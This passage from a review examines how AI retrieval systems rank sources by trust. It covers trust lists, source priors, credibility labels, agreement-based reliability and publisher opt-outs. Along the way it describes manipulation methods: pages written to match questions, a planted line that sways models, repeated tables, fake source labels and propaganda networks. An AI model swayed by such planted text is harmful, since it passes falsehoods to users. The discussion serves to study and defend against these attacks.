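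Different lists seem to agree fairly well. Lin, Lasser and colleagues compared several in 2023, merged them into one set of scores, and reported a "high level of correspondence" in their paper's title. This agreement eases the concern that any single organisation is biased. But raters who use similar criteria or look at each other's verdicts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Two lists can also rank sites in nearly the same order and still disagree about many sites close to a cut-off.

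Cut-offs matter because systems tend to apply them when using such lists. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helps readers judge news articles. In its stricter setting, the program keeps the top three relevant documents from domains that score at least 0.7 on the merged list. A domain that isn't on the list scores zero. Since the list mainly covers news, a specialist medical journal could easily be missing, and the program would then treat it like the worst misinformation sites.

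A single score for each site also hides differences between subjects. In the data collected by Li and colleagues, Bloomberg was right about only 83% of stock figures, compared with 94% for Google Finance. They suggest that Bloomberg defined some statistics, such as earnings per share, differently. That would be no reason to trust its closing prices less.

Most trust scores also cannot go straight into the odds formula. If the zero given to an unlisted domain were a probability, it would mean the source is always wrong, and its advice against aspirin would prove that the woman should take the tablets. On a yes-or-no question, a better default for an unknown source is 0.5, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the belief unchanged. A PageRank of 0.49 or a list score of 0.7 can help rank sources, but neither is an estimate of how often a source is right.

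Of the methods described here, only Knowledge-Based Trust and those closely related to it are designed to estimate that probability. For medical advice, someone would probably have to check a sample of each source's past answers. About 30 answers from each would usually be enough to tell a source that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. Telling 90% from 85% would take several hundred from each.

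## Whether trust ranking carries over to AI retrieval

The fifth premise of the replacement claim is that the system can tell good sources from bad. A model might do this by itself, using the names and text of the pages in its prompt. If it can't, the search system could rank trusted sources higher, as web search engines do, before the model reads anything.

### Whether models take account of the source

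In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested how models judge text without a source. They collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave five models one passage that argued yes and one that argued no, leaving out the web addresses. For every model except GPT-4, the answer usually agreed with the passage closer in meaning to the question.

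The researchers then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone made no difference or made a passage less likely to win. Adding the line "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, helped a lot. People treat references as a sign of credibility, but a model that ignores them isn't obviously making a mistake, since a supplement seller can add a few in minutes. The added line is more worrying because it is just as easy to add and it worked. These were 2023 models, and newer ones may be harder to sway this way.

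When models do see the source's name, it can matter more than the text. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 models to choose the better of two articles with the same content but different source names. Several models, mostly larger ones, consistently favoured certain names. In a second test, models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles changed which articles the models chose, and telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect.

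These preferences partly reflect expertise. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health, but 19% for papers on computer vision. That is encouraging for the aspirin question, although choosing a paper to read differs from deciding which of two claims is true.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. They measured how naming a source for each table changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. All the sources were fictional, so the models were responding to the type of source rather than to a familiar name.

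Repetition reversed this ranking. When the social media account's table appeared twice and the government's once, all the models favoured the social media account.

| Change to the social media side | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| The same account's table appears twice | 30 points |
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 34 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6 points |

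An independent second account adds evidence that a second copy from the same account does not. The models responded strongly to a repeated table and weakly to a second name, which is nearly the opposite of what this implies. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, removed nearly 80% of the effect in one small model. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting the duplicate would also have worked in their simple test. Removing duplicates is harder on the web, where copies differ in wording.

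### Whether the favoured sources are good ones

A model's preference for certain sources helps only if those sources are reliable. For their benchmark, Yao and colleagues had five open models score the authority of web domains and compared the scores with the domains' old PageRank values. The highest rank correlation was 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship, and it came from Qwen3-32B, the largest model, using domain names alone. When models compared several domains at once, adding text from the pages usually lowered the correlation, in one case from 0.74 to 0.63.

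Some of the disagreement seems to come from problems with the PageRank values. Spotify.com has a PageRank of zero. The education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, has a 2, but Qwen3-32B rated it 9. Yao and colleagues argue that PageRank underrates official sites that few other sites link to. They may be right, but an official site can still be out of date.

Their second test used 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D prevents heart disease and cancer. For each question, they collected ten pages from Bing, deliberately mixing high and low PageRank. The model scored the pages for relevance, usefulness in answering, or the authority of their web addresses, then answered from the highest-scoring page.

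| % correct | All ten pages | Most relevant page | Most useful page | Most authoritative page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

With all ten pages, the models did little better than guessing. Four of the five did even worse with only the most relevant page, presumably because misleading pages often match the question closely. Choosing by authority worked best for every model. Each score has a sampling error of four to five points, so the improvement is probably real for most models, though less clearly for Llama 3.1. This result is the best evidence that trust ranking can help an AI system. However, the researchers chose subjects on which low-authority pages often mislead, so the gain on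 ordinary questions is probably smaller.

### Adding trust to the ranking

The simplest way to add trust to a search is to multiply two numbers. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored each document as

score = similarity to the question × prior for its type of source.

The priors are set by hand, for example 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Suppose the JAMA article has a similarity of 0.6 to the 67-year-old's question, and a supplement seller's blog, written to match such questions, has 0.9. The blog ranks first on similarity alone, but multiplying each similarity by its prior puts the article ahead, 0.57 to 0.45.

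Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested this on ten medical questions and 120 documents of known source type. Using source priors raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. However, a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, whatever its source. It is odd that source priors helped so much with finding the right topic. Perhaps most of the relevant documents in this small collection came from highly rated types. In a larger collection, the same priors could just as easily promote a journal article on a different topic.

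Ten of the 120 documents contained planted falsehoods. On average, these took 1.6 of the top five places without the priors and 1.4 with them, though for two of the ten questions they took more places with the priors. The method reorders only the 15 documents most similar to the question, so if few of those are good, false ones will still reach the top five. All ten false documents were accurately labeled as AI-generated or written by users. False documents were harder to keep out when the researchers gave them better labels.

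A filter removes untrusted pages instead of moving them down. The program by Alwasiak and colleagues, described earlier, used one in 2025 at TREC, a series of search evaluations. If too few pages passed, it used the relevant pages it had. Its reports scored poorly for covering the points that human assessors wanted, averaging about 0.08, and nine of the 30 scored zero. The researchers say the evidence often only partially addressed an article's claims. They submitted only one version, so the scores don't show whether the filter helped or removed pages that the reports needed. Reordering pages by relevance had raised the average trust score of their domains even without the filter, so relevance and trust don't always conflict.

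### Giving the model trust labels

A system can also attach a credibility label to each passage and let the model weigh the passages. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) describes a method for training models to use such labels. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) object that many sources have no established reputation and that a good reputation doesn't guarantee reliability.

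Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested how models use such labels. They gave models a claim and evidence from labelled sources, then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the text. When labels changed from "high" to "low", the models almost always became less confident and asked more often for another search, which seems right. But swapping the labels also changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts, and up to half of those from a model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking.

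The odds rule in the previous section implies that when a journal and a blog disagree, the verdict should depend on which one supports the claim. Su and colleagues think labels should never change the verdict, because labels can be wrong and an attacker may be able to alter them, but this is too strict. However, one of their models sometimes switched between "supports" and "refutes" when every trusted source was relabeled untrusted, and no sensible weighing of the same evidence would justify that. Most changes were to or from "not enough information", which is easier to defend.

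Training can make models rely more on trust labels. After Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check facts, swapping the labels changed 15.0% of its confident verdicts, up from 10.5%, although trust was not part of the training reward. Every claim with a low-trust source in the training data was false, which may have encouraged the model to rely on the label. Su and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, once with the labels swapped. This reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's reliance on the labels in four of six tests but had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model.

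### Estimating reliability from agreement

Someone has to supply these labels, and nobody can check the whole web by hand. Hwang and colleagues instead estimate reliability from agreement, much as Knowledge-Based Trust does. Their system puts the same questions to each source separately and has a language model answer from that source's documents. It then takes repeated votes on the answers, with more weight for the better sources. With N sources, a source's weight is

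weight = N × (estimated reliability) − 1,

so a source that agrees with the accepted answers only one time in N has no influence.

For each question, the system consults only the four most reliable sources that have something relevant. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, this gave 76.8% correct answers, compared with 78.0% when it consulted all of them, and used 99% fewer tokens. Taking the four most reliable sources without checking their relevance gave only 68.9%, since even a very reliable source doesn't help if it doesn't cover the subject.

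Hwang and colleagues also simulated nine sources, each of which was right either 90% or 10% of the time. A simple majority vote became much less accurate once more than four sources were bad, while their weighted vote stayed far more accurate. No method based only on agreement could do this if the bad sources always gave the same wrong answer, so their errors presumably varied. In a coordinated campaign, the bad sources would give the same wrong answer.

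Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real claims, using Google News to check them. They estimated that one politician was right 17.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For a social media account that posts breaking news, they estimated 66%, compared with a true figure of 74%. The method judged individual claims correctly about 95% of the time for the politician but only 80% for the account, because few other sources had covered its recent posts. They expect the same difficulty with specialised topics. So the method is weakest on the kind of fact that a model is most likely to lose through an opt-out.

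*CrEst* (2025) also avoids human labels, by measuring how similar the retrieved documents are to one another. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine agreement with a small number of human ratings. Like TrustRank, their method starts from a few judged items and spreads trust along connections, but it connects documents instead of websites, and the connections can be negative. Let t be a document's trust score, between 0 and 1. The program chooses scores that keep the total of these penalties as low as possible:

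- (t₁ − t₂)² for two documents that support each other or come from the same source
- (t₁ + t₂ − 1)² for two documents that contradict each other
- (t − rating)² for a document that people have rated

Suppose a user's feedback gives the JAMA article a rating of 1. An old page contradicts the article, and a third page comes from the same site as the old one. All the penalties are zero if the article scores 1 and the other two pages score 0, so one rating determines all three scores. But if the only rating were a satisfied reader's thumbs-up for the old page, both pages from that site would score 1 and the JAMA article would score 0.

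Li and Chen report that their method gave more correct answers than the methods they compared it with, even when ratings were few or some were wrong. Two of their three tests had no real source information, so they invented sources and assigned true documents to some and planted false ones to others. This makes the task much easier, because one rating is then enough to judge every document from a source. On the real web, quality can vary within a source, as when a hospital site has both a current page on aspirin and an outdated one.

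### What changes when a model reads the results

A search engine shows ten results, and a reader who sees a journal listed below a supplement shop can choose the journal. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that readers have always varied in how well they do this, but their judgment could make up for some ranking errors. An assistant usually gives a single answer. The reader can still open the links, but only after the system has chosen which pages to rely on.

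A search engine only has to rank a journal above a shop's website. An AI assistant also needs a measure of how much more trustworthy the journal is, because that determines whether one journal article outweighs three old pages. If the assistant receives the ranked pages without their scores, it has no way to distinguish an excellent top page from one that is just better than the rest.

The assistant also needs a measure of how reliable each claim is, but nearly all the methods above score a domain or a type of source. Li and Chen score individual documents, and Khan and colleagues' results suggest that models take some account of subject, but neither of these can detect when advice has changed.

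### Text written for the model

People who wanted to cheat PageRank had to create or obtain links, but someone who wants to influence an assistant may only need to write a page that closely matches the question. The added line in Wan and colleagues' experiment is a simple example, and the false documents that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon planted worked the same way. Trust ranking should help here because a new website has no record and few links.

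A page's author could try to exploit trust ranking by faking the source, which is easy if the system accepts a label the author wrote. Faking is much harder if the system works out the source from the address it fetched, but the model may not recognise a genuine address. Khan and colleagues found that one model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when they gave its name, but only 53% when they gave its handle on X. They warn that a site could also imitate a trusted name closely enough to benefit from its reputation.

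Repetition can also help false stories get into a model's answers. A propaganda network can publish the same story on hundreds of sites, and Schuster and colleagues warn that models are vulnerable to this. It isn't clear how much effect such networks have. In the NPR and NewsGuard test described earlier, state-linked sites were more common in Claude's failed answers, but the chatbots still debunked most of the false stories.

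The research by Morgan Wack and others, described earlier, suggests that a shortage of reliable sources matters too. An assistant may repeat a false story mainly because no reliable source has written about it, or because those that have block the assistant. In either case, one good page that the assistant can read might do more to prevent this than detecting the network.

### When the trusted source refuses

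Web search engines mostly ranked pages that they could read. Links, or a list compiled by human raters, may identify JAMA Network as one of the best sources on aspirin, but if it refuses retrieval, an assistant can't use the content of its articles. The assistant then has to use the highest-ranked sources among those it can retrieve.

How much this matters depends on the next-best source. The model from the previous section assigns a probability of 0.20 to the advice not to start aspirin. An article from a journal that is right 95% of the time would raise this to 0.83. If the best remaining source is a hospital page that gives the same advice and is right 80% of the time, the probability would rise only to 0.50. If only the old pages remain, it would not rise at all.

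A system that always passes its top five pages to the model hides this loss, whereas one with an absolute standard could report that it found nothing good enough. The experiment by Su and colleagues gives some hope that this would work, because their models became less confident and requested more searches when every source had a low label. The system could also tell the woman that JAMA Network has an article on her question that it isn't allowed to read, and give her the link, since the publisher would probably welcome the visit.

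Another solution is to search only a collection of trusted sources that have given permission. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* observes that such a collection can't cover every question, while the open web covers almost everything but with uneven quality. Each time a reliable source refuses, a curated service covers less and an open one has to rely more on weaker sources.

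Missing sources also distort the trust scores of those that remain. Suppose five accurate sites and four inaccurate ones cover a subject, and the inaccurate ones all repeat the same error. A majority vote gets the right answer. If two of the accurate sites refuse retrieval, the error wins by four votes to three. A method that learns reliability from agreement would then trust the three remaining accurate sites less on the next question because they disagreed with the majority. Nobody seems to have tested this with real refusals, but it would be easy to run such an experiment without the sites whose robots.txt files refuse AI fetchers.

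A model's own judgement of a source depends on its training, but not only on the source's own text. The model can learn that JAMA is a respected journal from the thousands of other pages that mention it, even if it never trained on a JAMA article. A well-known publisher's reputation should therefore survive an opt-out fairly well, but a small specialist journal may have little reputation to begin with.

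Judging a page by whether its claims fit the model's existing knowledge is much riskier. Hwang and colleagues criticise an earlier method that rates documents this way, because retrieval is meant to make up for the limits of that knowledge. Suppose the model still gives the new advice a probability of 0.20 and uses that figure as the chance that the JAMA article is right. The odds of the new advice before reading are 0.25, and a source with a reliability of 0.20 multiplies them by 0.25. The probability falls to 0.06, so reading the correct article makes the model more confident in the old advice. The system can avoid this by estimating the journal's reliability from its answers to other questions, but only if the journal lets it read those answers.
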